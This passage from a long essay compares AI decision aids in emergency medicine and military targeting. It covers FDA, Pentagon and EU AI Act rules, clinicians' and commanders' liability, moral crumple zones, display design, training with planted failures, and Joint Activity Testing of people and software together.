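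Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and contractors took on a bigger role. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of these changes. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't rule it out, because deaths might have risen further without it.

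The official count was far lower. In February 2020, Africa Command accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Yet its internal documents listed allegations that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars has to rely on local reports, some of which may be mistaken or blame the wrong force. But an officer who judged an AI aid by the official count would think it made almost no mistakes.

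### How the rules treat urgency

American medical regulation becomes stricter when a decision is urgent, while the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for some urgent uses.

Under a 2016 US law, decision software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information about the patient, it must support a clinician's decision, and it must let the clinician review the basis of its advice. Aids for time-critical decisions fail the last condition. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to regulate software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An aid that tells a trauma leader to transfuse immediately would still count as a device because the decision is time-critical.

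The maker of an AI tool that counts as a medical device can sell it only after satisfying the FDA, often by showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The FDA's guidance is not binding law, but a company that ignores it risks enforcement.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. The provisions described here are from the 2023 text.

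The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the weapons must go through realistic testing and that their users must act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

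Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against time-critical or saturation attacks. This exemption is reasonable in that a crew with six seconds can't examine each missile. But the FDA treats a lack of time for human review as a reason for more scrutiny beforehand, and the same reasoning would apply to these weapons.

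It is also unclear how much the senior review has achieved. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to select, doesn't clearly count as a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software and sensors as a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, because people already confuse weapons that need an operator to choose the target with those that don't.

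Gallego feared that a 90-day deadline and an instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" would weaken the testing rules. Congress has considered writing some safeguards into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the House version as less detailed and the provisions' path through Congress as uncertain.

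The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that prioritises emergency calls or sorts emergency patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Hospitals and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act originally applied these duties to emergency triage from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

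The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A triage tool sold to both civilian hospitals and an army still has to comply, but a targeting aid built only for the army does not. Other law still applies to the targeting aid, such as Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it.

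| | FDA guidance | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Software that supports clinicians | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | High-risk AI, except purely military systems |
| Effect of urgency | Software counts as a medical device | Supervised defence against urgent attacks can skip senior review | Emergency triage counts as high-risk |
| Role of the person | Must have time to review the advice, or the software needs regulation | Must be able to exercise appropriate judgment | Must be able to understand, disregard and stop the system |

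Article 14 comes closest to addressing over-reliance, but a doctor with the right to disregard a recommendation may still have only ten seconds to find a reason to do so.

### When a clinician follows or overrules an aid

In American malpractice law, a patient must prove that a clinician fell below the standard of care and caused harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done under the same circumstances and time pressure. Following a decision aid is therefore not a complete defence, and overruling it is not negligence in itself. If a surgeon gives blood to a child with normal findings because the aid recommends it, a court could ask why the surgeon ignored the findings, but if the surgeon withholds blood and the child dies, the family's lawyer will cite the recommendation.

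Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the risk of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who departs from standard care on the software's advice can be sued if the treatment goes wrong, even if the advice is better on average. As more hospitals adopt an AI aid, the standard of care may shift, and ignoring the aid could become the riskier choice.

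Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice already affects how doctors are judged. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not make jurors similarly lenient.

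In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every flag, but many flags are false, and acting on those takes time away from other patients and may lead to needless tests.

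The patient can also sue the AI's maker or the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence. American courts have been slow to treat software as a product, and a maker can argue that the clinician made the final decision. A new EU directive explicitly includes software in product liability and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also makes defects in very complex technology easier for injured people to prove.

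### When a commander approves a wrongful strike

Commanders answer for their own orders. Before an attack, the law of war requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and using an AI tool doesn't remove that duty. A commander who knows that a tool often mistakes schools for barracks, and still bombs whatever it flags, is at fault.

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for what their forces do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, three things must be true:

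- The commander had effective control over forces that committed a crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

The United States hasn't joined the court but accepts the general principle.

The doctrine is poorly suited to honest mistakes made with an aid. Software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An analyst who sincerely believes a false label may not have committed one either, and without a subordinate's crime the commander can't be responsible under this doctrine. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which matters for cases such as Minab. Poor feedback also makes the second condition harder to prove, since a commander who never receives reports of errors can more easily deny that they should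 have known.

In October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched their description of the target and chose the hospital. The US military disciplined 16 people, with penalties ranging from suspension to removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital, a conclusion the charity disputed.

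States can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, but victims often have no practical way to claim it in court. In 1996, eight years after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed, without admitting legal liability. A malpractice case may also take years, but the patient's family can usually get the medical records and call their own expert, while a family in a bombed town rarely gets to see the military's file on the target.

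### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a "moral crumple zone" the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

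One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed only that the system had sent a valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had shut, and early accounts largely blamed them for the accident. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft.

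Human approval can put an officer in the same position. Even if the reviewer in the earlier example refused every strike in which they found an error, they would stop only about 17% of wrongful strikes. They could do nothing about the other 83%, but their name would still be on the approval. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often can't do the checking that oversight rules assume, so the rules can make flawed software look safe and shift responsibility away from those who chose it.

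One objection to Elish's argument is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber faced no criminal charges. But Elish's argument is that blame should match control, which is consistent with the driver being at fault. US accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of its drivers. A driver who has watched a car steer itself for months without trouble is likely to become less attentive.

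Blame also doesn't always fall where Elish predicts. The investigation into the *Vincennes* cleared the whole crew of culpable conduct, and the Defense Science Board faulted the Patriot's design and the authority that commanders had given it. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, following the AI's advice to give standard care protected the doctor. The greater risk in the military may be that nobody is held accountable. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it could be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Responsibility is easier to assign for most current aids, because somebody chose the software, decided how to test it and set the time allowed for review.

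Others defend holding one person answerable even when that person could not have known better. This gives the person a reason to prepare carefully and everyone affected someone to question. Ramos took this view in Afghanistan, immediately telling the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Many soldiers and surgeons would respect that. But the intercepts and the snipers' reports had been misleading too, and an inquiry that stopped with Ramos would not have found out why.

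## How to design and test decision aids for urgent use

Before a surgeon or an officer reads a recommendation, other people have decided what the screen shows, when it shows it, and how the team has practised with it. These choices can make bad advice easier or harder to catch, and some slow the user down by seconds.

### What to put on the screen, and when

In the trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues found that neither display measurably affected how long clinicians took to reach their first or final answer. That doesn't prove that using a recommendation takes no time. The narration set the pace for everyone, and a clinician who read the advice for ten seconds but kept the same answer would have the same recorded time as one who never read it.

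Recommendations did not clearly beat information synthesis in that experiment, so the best reason to add one may be to challenge a decision the leader has already made. A display could also help the leader decide what to find out next. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing how likely a missing result is to change the advice, how long it would take to get, and how the patient might change in the meantime. Suppose an ultrasound takes two minutes and would change the advice for 30% of children like the patient, while a CT scan takes 15 minutes and would change it for 35%. It is probably worth waiting for the ultrasound but probably not for the CT scan.

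Asking people to answer before they see the advice takes longer and helps some people more than others. In the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues gave one group a random mix of formats. Under the timer, its members took 66 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 43 seconds when they saw the advice first. Among the participants who over-relied most, answering first raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same either way. People who followed a lot of bad advice early in the session tended to keep doing so, so software could in principle learn which order suits each user. But this was an exploratory analysis of a game, and a trauma team shares one screen, which makes it harder to suit each user.

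Many trauma leaders decide before the AI's advice arrives, so requiring them to answer first would add little. The requirement would be more useful in a strike cell, where the software could hide the label "weapons store" until an analyst has noted what the video shows. This step might take ten seconds, and for a fixed building the analyst could do it days before the strike.

Changing the size and colour of a recommendation does not slow the user down. In the nursing experiment, participants seemed to give a solid red bar more weight than the evidence beside it, so designers could give a recommendation no more space than the findings that count against it. However, a leader at the foot of the bed may miss a small recommendation among 20 readings. The physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed wanted a clean display that highlights abnormal findings and changes over time. Designers could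 test how much prominence matters by showing the same prediction in two sizes.

### Confidence and explanations

A user can read a confidence figure in a second or two. Samu and colleagues report that such figures helped people compare the model's confidence with their own judgement and so calibrate their trust. But the figures have to be accurate, so that an aid showing 90% confidence is right in about 90% of those cases. If the aid moves to a hospital with different patients and is right in only 70% of them, a leader who trusts the figure will meet three times as many errors as they expect. The hospital therefore needs to check the figures on its own patients, and again after each software update.

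Explanations add reading time. At about 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, half the time that clinicians in the trauma experiment had left after the narration. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify.

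In an emergency, an explanation is most useful if the user can check it at a glance. A medical team leader can compare "pressure 70 and falling" with the monitor in two seconds, but can't check a ranked list of 30 factors in that time. For a military target, the best explanation may be the latest image and its date.

Explanations can also make people trust bad advice. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment in which conversational explanations increased users' confidence and trust but also their over-reliance. Highlighting the relevant parts of an image worked better in a task of aligning medical scans, where it improved precision without adding to the workload. But highlighting the right data did not protect the nurses from misleading predictions.

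### Steps that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person's first reaction so that they reason about the case. Checklists and diagnostic timeouts are older examples. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in which participants had to ask for the AI's advice, answer before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

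Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Samu and colleagues found that questions and feedback meant to encourage reflection often lowered performance. *Who Does What?* reports that forcing steps can worsen automation bias in some settings. One possible reason is that busy people learn the quickest way past the step.

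A forced step is more likely to be worth the delay if it gives the user new evidence. Opening the newest photograph of a building might take 20 seconds, but it could reveal a playground, whereas clicking an "Are you sure?" button takes two seconds and reveals nothing. Clinicians may resist steps that only create paperwork. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions to the software. A hospital could limit forced steps to cases where the clinician and the aid disagree and the next action is hard to undo.

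### Showing where an aid may be wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who ran the nursing experiment, are also drawing up design principles for these systems. The first, according to Ohio State University, is that a machine should show how its picture of the world is wrong, even when it can't detect the error itself. A display can do this by showing the software's assumptions. If it shows "pressure 110, taken nine minutes ago", a leader looking at a child who has since turned grey can see that the advice depends on an old reading.

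A target record needs at least three dates: when the newest image was taken, when someone last changed the entry, and when someone last compared the two. A single "last reviewed" date could have been falsely reassuring in Minab, where staff reviewed the school building several times without correcting the entry. The display should also show what information is missing. Mastrianni and colleagues think their display might have worked better if it had done this, with a line such as "abdomen: not yet examined".

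When records conflict, the software should flag the conflict, as Maven now can, and show both records. If a cuff gives a blood pressure of 110 and a sensor in an artery gives 70, showing only the average of 90 hides the disagreement. The display should also show when several reports come from the same source, such as one intercepted call.

The software can also compare a new case with the cases on which developers tested it. Suppose it finds 14 test patients of similar age, weight and vital signs, and it was wrong about four of them. That result is more useful to the leader than an overall accuracy of 80%, although with so few patients the true error rate could be from about 8% to 58%. The comparison can only use features in the record. It might identify an unusual toddler, but a school that the database lists as a naval building would look like any other naval building. People need the dates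 and the conflicting records to catch that error.

Too many of these warnings would add to alert fatigue, so designers should keep only those that could change what the user does. More broadly, DARPA's *EDGE* programme aims to develop tools for building and testing displays that show operators enough about a system's status to adapt the system in unusual situations.

### What to agree beforehand

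Teams can save time in an emergency by making some decisions in advance. Neerincx and colleagues recommend prepared routines, including "plays", set patterns of coordinated action as in sport. They also recommend "work agreements" about what the software may do and what it should report to whom. Their advice draws on earlier research and two expert workshops rather than a test of the whole approach. However, they cite a trial in a real command centre where shifting tasks between people and software as conditions changed made the work more efficient.

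A trauma team could agree on three things before a shift:

- **Thresholds.** At what risk does the team prepare blood, and at what risk does it normally give it?
- **Roles.** Who watches the display and reads out changes, and who is expected to object if the advice looks wrong?
- **Delegation.** Which steps may the software take without asking?

The easiest steps to delegate to software are those that use few resources and can be reversed. For example, the software could send the blood bank a request to prepare blood as soon as the risk passes a low threshold, while the leader still decides whether to give it. The hypothetical model from earlier catches 90% of the children who need blood and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At a hospital that treats 600 injured children a year, it would trigger about 79 requests, about 22 of them for children who need blood. Preparing blood for the other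 57 would take up staff time, but the blood bank could often return the blood to stock if it never left its container.

A strike cell could agree on how old a record may be before someone has to recheck it, what evidence each type of target requires, and who can halt the target list. Any authority it gives the software should end under set conditions, such as when a sensor fails. Conditions written in advance won't fit every situation, so someone also needs the power to suspend the agreement.

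People need to know what will happen to them if they overrule the aid. Clinicians in the trauma study worried that ignoring an aid's advice could lead to legal trouble or distrust within the team. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals set out the authority and legal protection of each role before they introduce the software. Although a hospital can't guarantee how a court will rule, it can promise not to discipline a nurse for raising a reasonable doubt.

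### Training with a faulty aid, and with none

A run of good advice may leave people badly prepared for the first mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures don't compare wrong suggestions with unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from the help of correct suggestions. Because every reader saw the same run of correct suggestions, the experiment can't show that the run caused the errors.

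Instructors could plant failures without warning after a series of correct recommendations. A trauma team might practise with a loose blood pressure cuff, a missing examination and a toddler unlike the patients in the data used to test the aid, and a strike cell with an old map and a convincing decoy. Emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* wanted to get better at checking AI output against a patient's symptoms and signs.

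Instructors should tell trainees right after each exercise what was true and which clue they could have used. Samu and colleagues report that feedback that brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy improved decisions, though it took mental effort. Teams also need new practice after a major software update, because the software may no longer make the mistakes they learned to expect and may make different ones.

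Practising without the aid prepares people for when it fails or an enemy jams it, and helps preserve their skills. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review suggesting that growing reliance on AI could gradually reduce doctors' opportunities to practise diagnosis. The type of support may also affect how much people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more when the AI gave explanations without recommendations than when they had no AI. Those who saw a recommendation after deciding learned nothing measurable. A trauma leader orders blood for few children a year, so most practice has to come from simulation. A hospital could run one session in four with the aid's display switched off.

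### How Joint Activity Testing works

Morey and Rayo's laboratory at Ohio State University has developed a method for testing people and software together. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say the aim is to see how performance changes as the challenge increases, and so to anticipate situations that the test did not include. The nursing experiment used this approach. A simplified test has six steps:

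1. Choose people who resemble the real users, and decide what counts as a good decision.
2. Choose a range of difficult cases, including some in which the aid is good, some in which it is mediocre and some in which it is badly wrong.
3. Have people judge cases with no aid and with each version of the display, and rotate the cases so that no version gets the easy ones.
4. Record how accurate the decisions are and how long they take.
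5. Plot performance against the quality of the aid's advice, with a separate line for each display and one for people working alone.
6. See how steeply each line falls and where it drops below the line for people working alone.

Ohio State engineers call a system brittle if its performance collapses when conditions get harder. The invented results below, in correct decisions per 100, show how an average can hide brittleness. For simplicity, all the cases are equally hard for people without an aid.

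| | Aid good | Aid mediocre | Aid badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Display A | 90 | 72 | 30 |
| Display B | 82 | 74 | 62 |

If the aid is good in 80% of cases, mediocre in 15% and badly wrong in 5%, display A gives about 84 correct decisions per 100 and display B about 80. If the aid is used somewhere less familiar and those shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, display A falls to about 71 and display B to 75. A hospital that knows its patients well might reasonably choose A, while an army that doesn't know where it will fight next has more reason to choose B.

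The developers admit that the method is slow, expensive and demanding. Most of the laboratory's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. In AI Frontiers, they also warn against simply fixing each failure that a test reveals, since every test misses some failures and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from unexpected mistakes. A randomised trial with real emergencies, like the one in Copenhagen, measures real-world effects directly, so the developers overstate their case when they call this kind of testing the only reliable way to predict those effects. Joint Activity Testing is more useful before such a trial, and in the many military settings where a trial would be impossible.

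Computer simulation can help designers narrow down their options before testing them with people. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a drone that scans roads for mines so that a ground vehicle can choose a safe route. The AI classified roads faster than the human, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. Changing only the human's role, for example from approving the AI's choice to picking from several options, significantly changed the results. The pair's performance did not always fall between that of the human alone and the AI alone, and a larger map changed which arrangements did well. The simulated humans were only sets of rules, so a good result would be a reason to test an arrangement with real people before adopting it.

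Tests in real working conditions remain rare. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* covers 13 reports on software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working together on live tasks.

### A test for a trauma display

Suppose a hospital wants to compare four options: no display, information synthesis, synthesis with an early recommendation, and synthesis with a late one. It writes 12 simulated cases, four each with good, mediocre and badly wrong advice. Two of the cases with badly wrong advice should be ones clinicians normally find easy, because the nurses' performance fell most on cases they could judge well alone.

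Each leader works through all 12 cases with a team and a mannequin, using each display for one case of each kind. With 24 leaders, the hospital gets 24 decisions for each combination of display and advice. That is enough to reveal a large drop like display A's, but each percentage could be off by about 20 points either way. The hospital would need about 96 leaders to halve that margin.

The testers record whether the leader made the right decision, how long it took, and whether anyone voiced a doubt. They also set the standard in advance. They might reject any display that, compared with no display, lowers the share of right decisions by more than ten percentage points when the advice is badly wrong, or delays correct transfusions by more than 15 seconds on average. With only 24 leaders, they could not tell whether a display met the ten-point standard.

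### A test for a targeting display

For a targeting aid, an army would need to test a whole strike cell, including the analyst, the lawyer and the commander. People outside the cell would prepare 30 sites whose true use they know, some from past imagery and some on a training range. Some sites would include evidence that could lead the aid into error, such as a ten-year-old record of a building that is now a school, a decoy missile truck, or three reports from one source. Others would be real military targets, a few of which would disappear within minutes.

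The evidence that exposes each error should be outside the target file but accessible to the cell. Testers then record how many wrongful strikes the cell approves, how many lawful targets it misses, how long each decision takes, and what evidence people opened before approving. They can plot wrongful approvals against the age of the record, and repeat the exercise at five, 20 and 50 targets an hour to find the pace at which the cell stops catching errors.

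The National Academies committee also stresses testing in abnormal situations, so some test runs should include a lost data link or a jammed sensor. The army should have a separate team invent new enemy tricks for each exercise, since the testers won't think of them all.

### What carries over between medicine and defence

Most of the interface choices and training methods carry over, but the thresholds and some kinds of evidence do not.

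| Measure | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Showing the age and source of data | Yes, though a blood pressure reading can be out of date in minutes and a map in years, and secrecy may limit what an officer can see |
| Agreeing on thresholds in advance | The method does, but the figures don't, because the costs of error differ |
| Training with planted failures | Yes, though military training also needs deliberate deception |
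| Measuring accuracy, decision time and correct overrides | Yes, if the testers know the true answers |
| Randomised trials in live use | Common in medicine, but an army can't ethically use them to test strikes |
| Following up real outcomes | Often possible for patients, but much harder after a strike |

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* recommends that evaluations in nursing also consider measures such as workload, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. A command post could use the same measures. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for after-action reports on where an AI's choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Hospitals could borrow the military's after-action reports. They already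 review unexpected deaths, and could also review cases in which someone caught the software's mistake in time.

### When every second counts

For some decisions, the delay from all these checks would lead to deaths. An officer with six seconds to stop a missile shouldn't have to open a second screen, and under the rule for when to check, a clinician should act at once if delay does enough harm. In such cases, the safeguards have to come from testing and from limits that people set beforehand.

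But many of the measures here take little or no time during the emergency. Displaying a recommendation less prominently, agreeing on a threshold before the shift and practising the response to a loose blood-pressure cuff may even save time. Teams can also start the reversible part of an action while they check. If blood takes four minutes to arrive and rechecking the cuff takes 30 seconds, the leader can order the blood and recheck the pressure while waiting. An aircraft can fly towards a suspected missile truck while an analyst opens the latest image, so only the decision to fire has to wait.

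The objection is strongest against adding one check after another. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases, each error causes 20 units of harm, and each ten-second check catches half of the remaining errors. The first check prevents 1 unit of harm per case on average, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. If delay causes 1 unit of harm a minute, each check adds about 0.17 units of harm, so only the first three prevent more harm than they cause.
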